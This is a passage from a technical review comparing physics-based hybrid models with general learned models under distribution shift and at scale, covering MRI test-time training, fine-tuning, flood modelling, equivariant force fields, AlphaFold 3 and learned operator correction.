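A model can also adjust to the new data before it answers. In the noisy pixel example, it can do this without any true images. After the images changed, the readings had a variance of 0.17. If the noise variance is known to be 0.01, the true values must have a variance of 0.16, which gives the correct factor of 0.16/0.17 ≈ 0.94.

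For a reconstruction network f with weights θ, *test-time training* usually minimises a loss such as

‖H f_θ(y) − y‖ / ‖y‖,

where y is the new scan. This is the training penalty from the discussion of regularisation, now applied after training as well, at the price of a small training run for each scan or patient.

Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, added a self-supervised loss to the original training as well, to prepare the network for adjustment at test time. For four natural shifts in MRI, the method essentially closed the gap to a network trained on the new kind of data. Diverse training data usually closes less of the gap. However, the method takes a lot of computation, and the loss depends only on the measured part of the image. In the two-pixel example, it would be zero for the wrong answer (3, 1). The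 method helps in practice because a network uses the same weights for the whole image, so an improvement in the measured part tends to carry over to the rest.

Later work tries to make the adjustment faster and more stable. Adapting to one slice at a time is slow and can overfit, while adapting to many slices at once tends to blur the details that distinguish them. *D2SA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) works in two stages. It first uses a few slices from a patient to learn how to rescale and shift the network's internal features for that patient. It then freezes most of the network and refines each slice with a small module that smooths flat regions and preserves edges. Across four data shifts, this improved both a U-Net and a variational network and shortened the adaptation. Meta-TTT, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues cite, uses meta-learning to prepare a network to adapt to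 very little data.

Learned regularisers adapt to each scan by design, and some transferred well from photographs to CT. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) gives similar evidence for MRI. Its prior is a diffusion model, which learns what images look like by learning to remove noise from them. On brain images that differed from the training data in both anatomy and contrast, its best version was about 2 dB better than total variation for every sampling pattern. An end-to-end variational network did worse than the learned prior on every pattern. A regulariser can still push a reconstruction towards the wrong image, as the pixel example showed, but the readings correct this wherever they contain information.

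### Fine-tuned and meta-learned models

*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) recommends that a hospital with a few complete scans from its new machine fine-tune a network on them. Fine-tuning improves the model for the data in the new examples, but its effect on other data is less obvious.

Suppose a small model predicts b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂). Pretraining has set a₁ = a₂ = 1, which gives good features for a new task whose correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂). The output weight b is new and starts at 0.5. Every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0. If the designer freezes the features and trains only b, then b ends at 2 and the model is right for every input.

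If the designer trains all the weights together in small steps, both b and a₁ change. They stop at b ≈ 1.29 and a₁ ≈ 1.55, whose product is 2, so the model again fits all the examples. But a₂ stays at 1 because no example involved it. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model now predicts 1.29, when the correct answer is 2. Full fine-tuning has damaged a part of the model that the new data never touched, and a validation set from the same source wouldn't reveal this. Training b first and the other weights afterwards avoids the problem, because the error is already zero by the time the other weights can change.

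The example favours freezing because the pretrained features were right. When those features lack something the new task needs, full fine-tuning is better. The choice therefore depends on whether one trusts the old features more than the new data, and the new data alone isn't enough to decide.

Long training has a similar effect in real networks. Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on one type of brain scan and tracked its accuracy on those scans and on knee scans. Both improved until about the fifteenth pass through the data. After that, accuracy on brains kept rising slowly while accuracy on knees fell sharply. They call this distributional overfitting, and note that Wortsman and colleagues saw something similar when fine-tuning CLIP, a large model that links images to text. Stopping early lowers accuracy on the familiar data only slightly, but the user needs some shifted data to know when to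 stop.

Meta-learning prepares a model for new tasks, which is a kind of shift, but only for tasks from the family it was meta-trained on. Outside that family it can do worse than a model without meta-training, as happened with MAML on bird species and with the larger divisors in the remainder problem. With a prior-data fitted network, the designers have to simulate the shift in advance, as the TabPFN-3 team did.

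### Floods and weather beyond the record

Extremes are hard for purely learned models because the models' equations can limit their output. A standard LSTM, for example, predicts streamflow as b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, where each memory output hᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so its prediction can never exceed b + Σ|wᵢ|. If b = 2 and there are three outputs with weights 10, 5 and 5, the model cannot predict more than 22 mm a day, however much rain falls. Training on hundreds of catchments raises this ceiling, because the weights must be large enough for the worst flood in any of them.

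The ceiling may be one reason an LSTM predicted that so little of the extra rain in Li and colleagues' enlarged storms would reach the river.

A model with a built-in water store has no such ceiling. Suppose the soil can hold 100 mm of water, already contains 80 mm, and sheds the excess. A 50 mm storm then produces 30 mm of runoff, or 60% of the rain, while a 200 mm storm produces 180 mm, or 90%. A model that had learned only the proportion from the smaller storm would predict 120 mm for the larger one. The built-in store gets the larger flood right because it represents the soil's limited capacity, which is why the proportion changes.

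The hybrid model copes with an extreme storm only if its soil capacity is correct, and ordinary weather may not determine that capacity. If no storm on record brought more than 15 mm, the soil never overflowed, and any capacity of at least 95 mm fits the record. The predicted runoff from a 200 mm storm could then be anything from zero to 185 mm, even though the physics ensures that all the water is accounted for.

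The choice of processes matters as well. In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started with a mass-conserving network that has a single store and added hydrological processes one at a time, including a limited soil capacity like the one above. They tested the models on daily streamflow in 15 American catchments from five climate regions. Adding processes generally improved the predictions, and the best versions came close to an LSTM. Drainage into deep ground helped substantially in dry and snowy catchments but lowered accuracy in rainy ones. A structure that suits one climate can therefore reduce accuracy in another, which matters for river models used in a changing climate. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared catchments and did not move a trained model from one climate to another.

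Hybrid weather models divide the work in a similar way. NeuralGCM computes the large-scale movement of the air from physical equations and uses a network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. In a record heatwave the equations still hold and only the network has to extrapolate, whereas a purely learned model has to extrapolate throughout. The hybrid can therefore be expected to do better, but how much better depends on how much of the extreme comes from the processes that the network handles.

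### Matching the route to the shift

When the measuring device changes in a known way, the safest models are those that take its description, H, as an input at the time of use. These include learned regularisers and unrolled networks that train only the solver's settings. An unrolled network loses this advantage if it estimates part of H or has absorbed H into its learned matrices. A general network copes if its training included simulated versions of the device.

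When the images or other inputs change, knowledge of the measurement helps little, because the error lies in what the device did not measure. Broad training data helps most, for both hybrids and general networks. Test-time training is the best remedy for the remaining error if the user has enough computing power. Fine-tuning is simpler when a few labelled examples of the new kind of data exist, though the user should then keep the old model for the old kind.

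Hybrids have their strongest advantage when physical parameters fall outside the training range. A correct equation still holds there, so the designer only has to give it accurate parameter values, either by fitting them again or by retraining the encoder on simulated cases. The designer can also evaluate a training penalty on conditions that nobody has measured, such as a higher flow speed or a different temperature, but must choose those conditions before training ends. A meta-learned model needs whole tasks from the wider range.

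Extreme events combine these difficulties. A hybrid with a built-in conservation law or store gives predictions that grow with the event in a physically possible way. Fine-tuning and meta-learning cannot guarantee this without examples of similar size. However, the record may still not determine the parameters that govern the extreme. For a dam or flood wall, an engineer would do better to run the hybrid with every storage capacity that fits the record and plan for the worst result than to rely on the one capacity chosen in training.

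## Whether built-in structure still helps as data and computing power grow

Most of the evidence for hybrids so far comes from small datasets or from conditions outside the training data. Sutton's forecast concerns the opposite case, where data and computing power are plentiful and a general model can learn whatever a designer would have built in. To test it, researchers have to train models with and without a prior at many sizes. They have done this most directly for *equivariance*, the property that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way:

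f(g · x) = g · f(x) for every transformation g in a chosen set.

If someone rotates a molecule, for example, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Its energy stays the same, a special case called invariance.

### Sharing weights across rotations

A *neural force field* predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, replacing slow quantum calculations. Suppose such a network has to predict the force that a neighbour at position r exerts on an atom in two dimensions. A general linear layer computes Mr, where M is a matrix of four weights. One training example, with the neighbour at (1, 0) and a force of (0.5, 0), determines the first column of M. The second column keeps its random starting values, so the predicted force for a neighbour at (0, 1) is arbitrary.

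An equivariant layer computes w · r, where r is the arrow to a neighbouring atom and w is a single weight. The same example sets w to 0.5, which makes the layer correct for a neighbour in any direction. Real force fields replace w with a small network whose inputs, such as the distance to the neighbour, don't change under rotation. They add up the scaled arrows for all neighbours, and the sum rotates with the molecule. Some architectures also use higher-order features, which describe finer directional patterns but take more computation.

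With *data augmentation*, the network learns the symmetry from examples instead. The designer adds copies of each training example in random orientations and rotates the correct answers to match. Here, a copy with the neighbour at (0, 1) and a force of (0, 0.5) determines the second column of M. A deep network isn't linear, so it can be right at 0° and 90° but wrong at 45°. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the remaining error under random augmentation shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

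Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate how many transformed copies of each training example a model needs to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the important neighbours lie within 4 Å. Covering all directions then takes 4π · 4²/0.1² ≈ 20,000 copies, which is feasible with a large dataset. Mirror images need only one extra copy. But an atom with 30 neighbours would need 30! ≈ 10³² copies for the model to learn that their order doesn't matter, so nearly all modern force fields build that symmetry in. "Unconstrained" force fields usually leave out only the rotational symmetry.

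Learned symmetry remains inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many force fields for equivariance. Those with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, mostly 1.000, while those that have to learn it scored near zero. The consequences can be mild. Bigi and colleagues used an unconstrained model to relax 256,963 crystals to a nearby low-energy state, and 70% kept their original symmetry under a strict tolerance and 88% under a looser one. Averaging the predictions over several rotations reduces the error further but requires running the model several times.

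### Two matched transformers

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares two models on a task with an exact symmetry and a practically unlimited supply of simulated data. Between three and ten rigid objects fall and collide, and each model predicts their next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. One model is an ordinary transformer. The other, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, is equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections but otherwise follows the transformer design closely.

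They fitted the loss of each model with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of data processed in training. The computation C is proportional to N · D. Dividing it optimally between the two gives

L = F/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, loss fell as a power of computation, with an exponent γ of 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, which has symmetry built in. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no clear evidence that either improves faster. But the equivariant model had about half the loss at every amount of computation. To match it, the ordinary transformer would need 2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13 times as much computation.

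This assumes that an operation takes equally long in both models. Training runs with the same nominal operation count differed in duration by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently. Much of the advantage could therefore disappear when measured in hours, unless someone optimises that software.

Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the computing budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the equivariant model performed far better than the ordinary transformer. Data augmentation closed this gap when training passed over the same examples thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model still performed better.

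### Four force fields with different exponents

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a gap that widens with scale. They trained four architectures on 34 million molecular structures in one pass over the data, enlarging each model until it filled the memory of one graphics card. By their formula, training the largest unconstrained model took about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, within the range that Brehmer and colleagues tested. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent.

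| Architecture | Geometric information it uses | Largest model | Exponent γ | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 79 million weights | 0.142 | 130-fold |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 63 million | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 8.3 million | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Higher-order features | 3.7 million | 0.403 | 5.6-fold |

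On the fitted curves, the unconstrained model's loss is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁶ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The exponents also differed when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours of computing time instead of operations. They conclude that designers should not rely on a model to learn symmetry by itself, especially at scale.

They tested whether less computationally demanding methods could give an unconstrained model the same exponent. Adding a training penalty, computed on five rotated copies of each molecule, improved data efficiency slightly, but it took six times the computation per example and did not change the exponent for computation. Averaging over rotations at test time lowered the loss a little and stopped helping after about 32 rotations. In a separate experiment with 1% of the data and 100 passes, the unconstrained model overfitted without augmentation. Augmentation restored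 its old exponent of about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN still grew with computation.

However, the table doesn't show that symmetry itself causes the steeper curves. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations by design, but their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, and EGNN's is closer to the unconstrained model's than to eSEN's. Architectures further down the table can describe the arrangement of the atoms more finely.

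Theory also predicts that built-in symmetry raises the exponent for model size, but by much less than experiments have found. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate the effect of removing rotations and translations for a molecule. The positions of 30 atoms are 90 numbers, six of which only fix the molecule's place and orientation. Removing those six leaves 84, which should multiply the exponent by 1 + 6/84, an increase of about 7%. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured an exponent of 0.28 without constraints, so the prediction for symmetric models is 0.30. The three symmetric models had exponents of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.82. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that rotations seem too small a part of the problem to explain their result.

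Architecture can also change a scaling exponent where no geometry is involved. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report steeper scaling curves for language models that grow during training (*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*). One such model matched an older model on a standard benchmark with about a twentieth of the computation, and the saving increases with scale.

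### Where the studies conflict

In the two scaling studies, replacing the plain model with the most symmetric one had similar effects on how the loss scales with data but opposite effects on how it scales with model size. The exponent β, which describes how fast the loss falls with more data, roughly doubled in both studies (from 0.38 to 0.73 for colliding objects and from 0.31 to 0.75 for molecules). The exponent α, which describes the same for model size, fell from 0.91 to 0.35 for colliding objects but rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for molecules. The two changes therefore cancel for colliding objects and add up for molecules.

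The two studies differ in their comparisons as well as their tasks. Brehmer and colleagues compared two models that were as alike as possible apart from the symmetry, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four quite different designs. The closely matched pair is the better test of symmetry itself, and it showed a constant advantage for the symmetric model. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular study is more useful for choosing a force field, provided that its unconstrained model is a strong one.

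Bigi and colleagues give reason to doubt that. Their model, PET, applies a standard transformer to the surroundings of each atom, while the unconstrained model in the molecular study was a simple five-layer network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a transformer, but it barely learned when they fed it raw coordinates and let every atom attend to every other. With 730 million weights, PET scored 0.924 at identifying stable crystals, against 0.925 for eSEN, and predicted crystal vibrations more accurately. On another benchmark, a version with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of molecules and lower force errors on five.

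PET took three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, but each pass takes less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the total was about the same. So a longer training schedule and a better unconstrained architecture can make up for the missing symmetry. Bigi and colleagues developed PET, and they compared finished models without measuring scaling exponents, so the gap could reopen with more computation. They also kept the law that forces should be the slope of an energy. Models that predicted forces directly often did worse in practical calculations, even when their test errors were as low.

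Built-in symmetry still helps smaller models if it is well designed. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) tests networks that estimate the effect of turbulence too fine for a flow simulation to resolve. These networks must be small because they run at every point of the simulation. An equivariant convolutional network beat ordinary convolutional networks, with and without augmentation, at every dataset size. A second symmetric design, which processes each point separately, did worse than its unconstrained counterparts at every size.

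Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) took a middle course in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*. They examined which aspects of physical symmetry unconstrained networks fail to learn, and found that adding only the structure needed to fix those failures improved both stability and accuracy.

### What AlphaFold 3 gave up

The best-known move away from equivariance was in biology. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, had an equivariant structure module that placed a reference frame on each amino acid and computed the angles of the side chains. AlphaFold 3 (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*) instead uses a diffusion model, which starts with all the atoms at random positions and removes the noise directly from their coordinates,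 step by step. According to a review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, the new module abandons nearly everything that people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

Dropping amino-acid frames and rotational equivariance made AlphaFold 3 simpler and removed an assumption that no longer held. The model predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules, and a drug molecule has no amino acids on which to place a frame. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that working on raw coordinates lets the model handle the chemistry of general small molecules. This reason alone doesn't justify giving up equivariance, because designers could have kept the rotational symmetry and dropped only the frames.

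*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend since AlphaFold 3 towards plain transformers trained with data augmentation, especially in models that generate structures from large datasets. MCF, TransIP, Zatom-1 and TABASCO follow it because augmentation gives similar performance to built-in symmetry with simpler code and less computation. These tasks also involve only a few symmetries, including the angle-preserving ones, which transformers learn efficiently.

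AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that equivariance is unnecessary for this task, but weak evidence that equivariance was holding the earlier system back, because its designers changed the training method and the range of molecules at the same time. The new system also kept other prior knowledge, as it still compares a protein with related sequences from other organisms, though it relies on them less.

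Force fields have moved away from built-in symmetry to a lesser extent. *UBio-MolFM* (2026), a general model for large biological molecules in water, keeps equivariance, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. MACE, NequIP and several other widely used families are also equivariant, while PET and Orb are not. Force fields may differ from protein structure generators here because of how they are used. A generated protein structure is equally good in any orientation, so a slightly inexact symmetry does little harm, whereas a simulation feeds the force field's errors back into the next time step. Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the atoms at random before every step so that these errors don't build up in one direction.

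### The price of a wrong prior

Rotation equivariance suits molecules because empty space has no preferred direction, but on Earth gravity supplies one. Suppose a rotation-equivariant model has to predict how a ball at rest in mid-air will move, and its only input is the ball. Rotating the ball leaves the input the same, so the predicted movement must also stay the same under every rotation, which is possible only if the model predicts no movement. It will therefore predict that the ball stays in the air, however many falling balls it is trained on. Brehmer and colleagues avoided this by giving the model the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

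Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, deliberately built the wrong symmetry into a network. The task was to classify points in a plane by a pattern of petals that repeats n times around a circle. One network averaged its output over the n correct rotations, and another averaged over n rotations of the wrong size. The second did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry. The study was small and exploratory, but one would expect this result, because averaging over the wrong angles mixes points from different classes.

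The same thing happens when the physics in a hybrid doesn't match the real device. The CT formula, which Melnyk and Neumayer derive for a beam that fades at a single rate, ignores the range of energies in a real beam. If half of the beam fades at rate 1 and half at rate 2, a thickness x of tissue gives the reading

y = −log(½e⁻ˣ + ½e⁻²ˣ).

Tissue thicknesses of 1 and 2 give readings of 1.38 and 2.57, so doubling the thickness doesn't double the reading. Suppose a hybrid assumes that thickness is proportional to the reading and learns only a scale factor. If both thicknesses are equally common, the best factor is 0.767, which gives estimates of 1.06 and 1.97. The mean squared error is 0.0022, and more data will not reduce it. Among the CT experiments by Maier and colleagues, the one at 128 × 128 pixels shows the effect of this kind of error, as the dense matrix overtook the hybrid there.

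### Correcting the operator

The remedy is *learned operator correction*, the subject of a 2021 paper by Lunz, Hauptmann and colleagues. The designer keeps the approximate formula and trains a small model to translate between its idealised readings and the real ones. In the example, adding a second learned term gives x̂ = 0.661y + 0.046y², which is exact for both training examples. For a new thickness of 1.5, it gives 1.4996. The correction needs little data because the formula is already nearly right.

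This works so well because each reading determines the thickness. But often the approximation discards information that the device records. Suppose the true reading from two pixels is x₁ + 0.2x₂, but the simplified operator H measures only x₁. The images (1, 1) and (1, 0) then have the same idealised reading, 1, but their true readings are 1.2 and 1, so no function of the idealised reading can be right for both. If the two pixels are usually equal in the training images, the correction will learn to multiply by 1.2. This assumes that the pixels are equal, so it may fail when the images change.

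A solver has a further problem with such a correction. Let F be the learned correction, so that F(Hx) predicts the real reading. The gradient of the misfit ½‖F(Hx) − y‖² is

Hᵀ F′(Hx)ᵀ (F(Hx) − y).

Because every step begins with Hᵀ, the solver can only change what H measures. In the two-pixel example, it would adjust x₁ but never x₂, although the real device responds to both. So the designer has to correct the back-projection Hᵀ as well, for example with a learned correction that replaces (1, 0) with (1, 0.2).

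The training data must pair known objects with accurate readings, which can come from scans of test objects or from an accurate but slow simulation. The correction must also stay small so that it doesn't replace the physical model, as the networks attached to river models did.

### When the curves cross

A simpler version of the floor-and-slope formula from the CT experiments captures both sides of the argument. Let N now be the number of training examples, and suppose that the general model is large enough to have no floor of its own:

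error of the general model ≈ a/N,

error of the hybrid ≈ m + b/N.

m is the floor caused by the mismatch, and b is smaller than a because the hybrid has less to learn. The general model overtakes the hybrid when N exceeds (a − b)/m. With a = 10, b = 0.1 and m = 0.0022 from the example, this happens at about 4,500 examples. If the built-in knowledge is exact, m is zero and the general model never overtakes the hybrid.

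A model with an exact prior can still perform worse than a less constrained model given the same amount of computation. Equivariance does not impose a minimum error on molecular models, and its advocates and critics mostly disagree about whether it justifies the extra work per operation. If the curves of loss against computation have the same slope for both models, as with the colliding objects, a fixed advantage in loss is equivalent to a fixed multiple of computation, and sufficiently slow software cancels it at every scale. If the symmetric model has a steeper slope, as in the molecular study, slow software only increases the scale at which it moves ahead.

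The formula is also a reason for designers to choose carefully which part to fix. For instance, hybrid weather models keep accurate equations fixed and use the network for processes such as clouds, whose formulas are much cruder.

How soon a general model catches up depends on how fast the data grow. A team that starts with 100 examples and doubles them every year, perhaps by simulation, reaches the crossover at 4,500 examples in about five and a half years. A hospital that starts with the same number but adds 10% a year takes 40 years. Halving the hybrid's mismatch divides the squared error m by four, which moves the crossover to 18,000 examples. The team then reaches it two years later, and the hospital about 15 years later.
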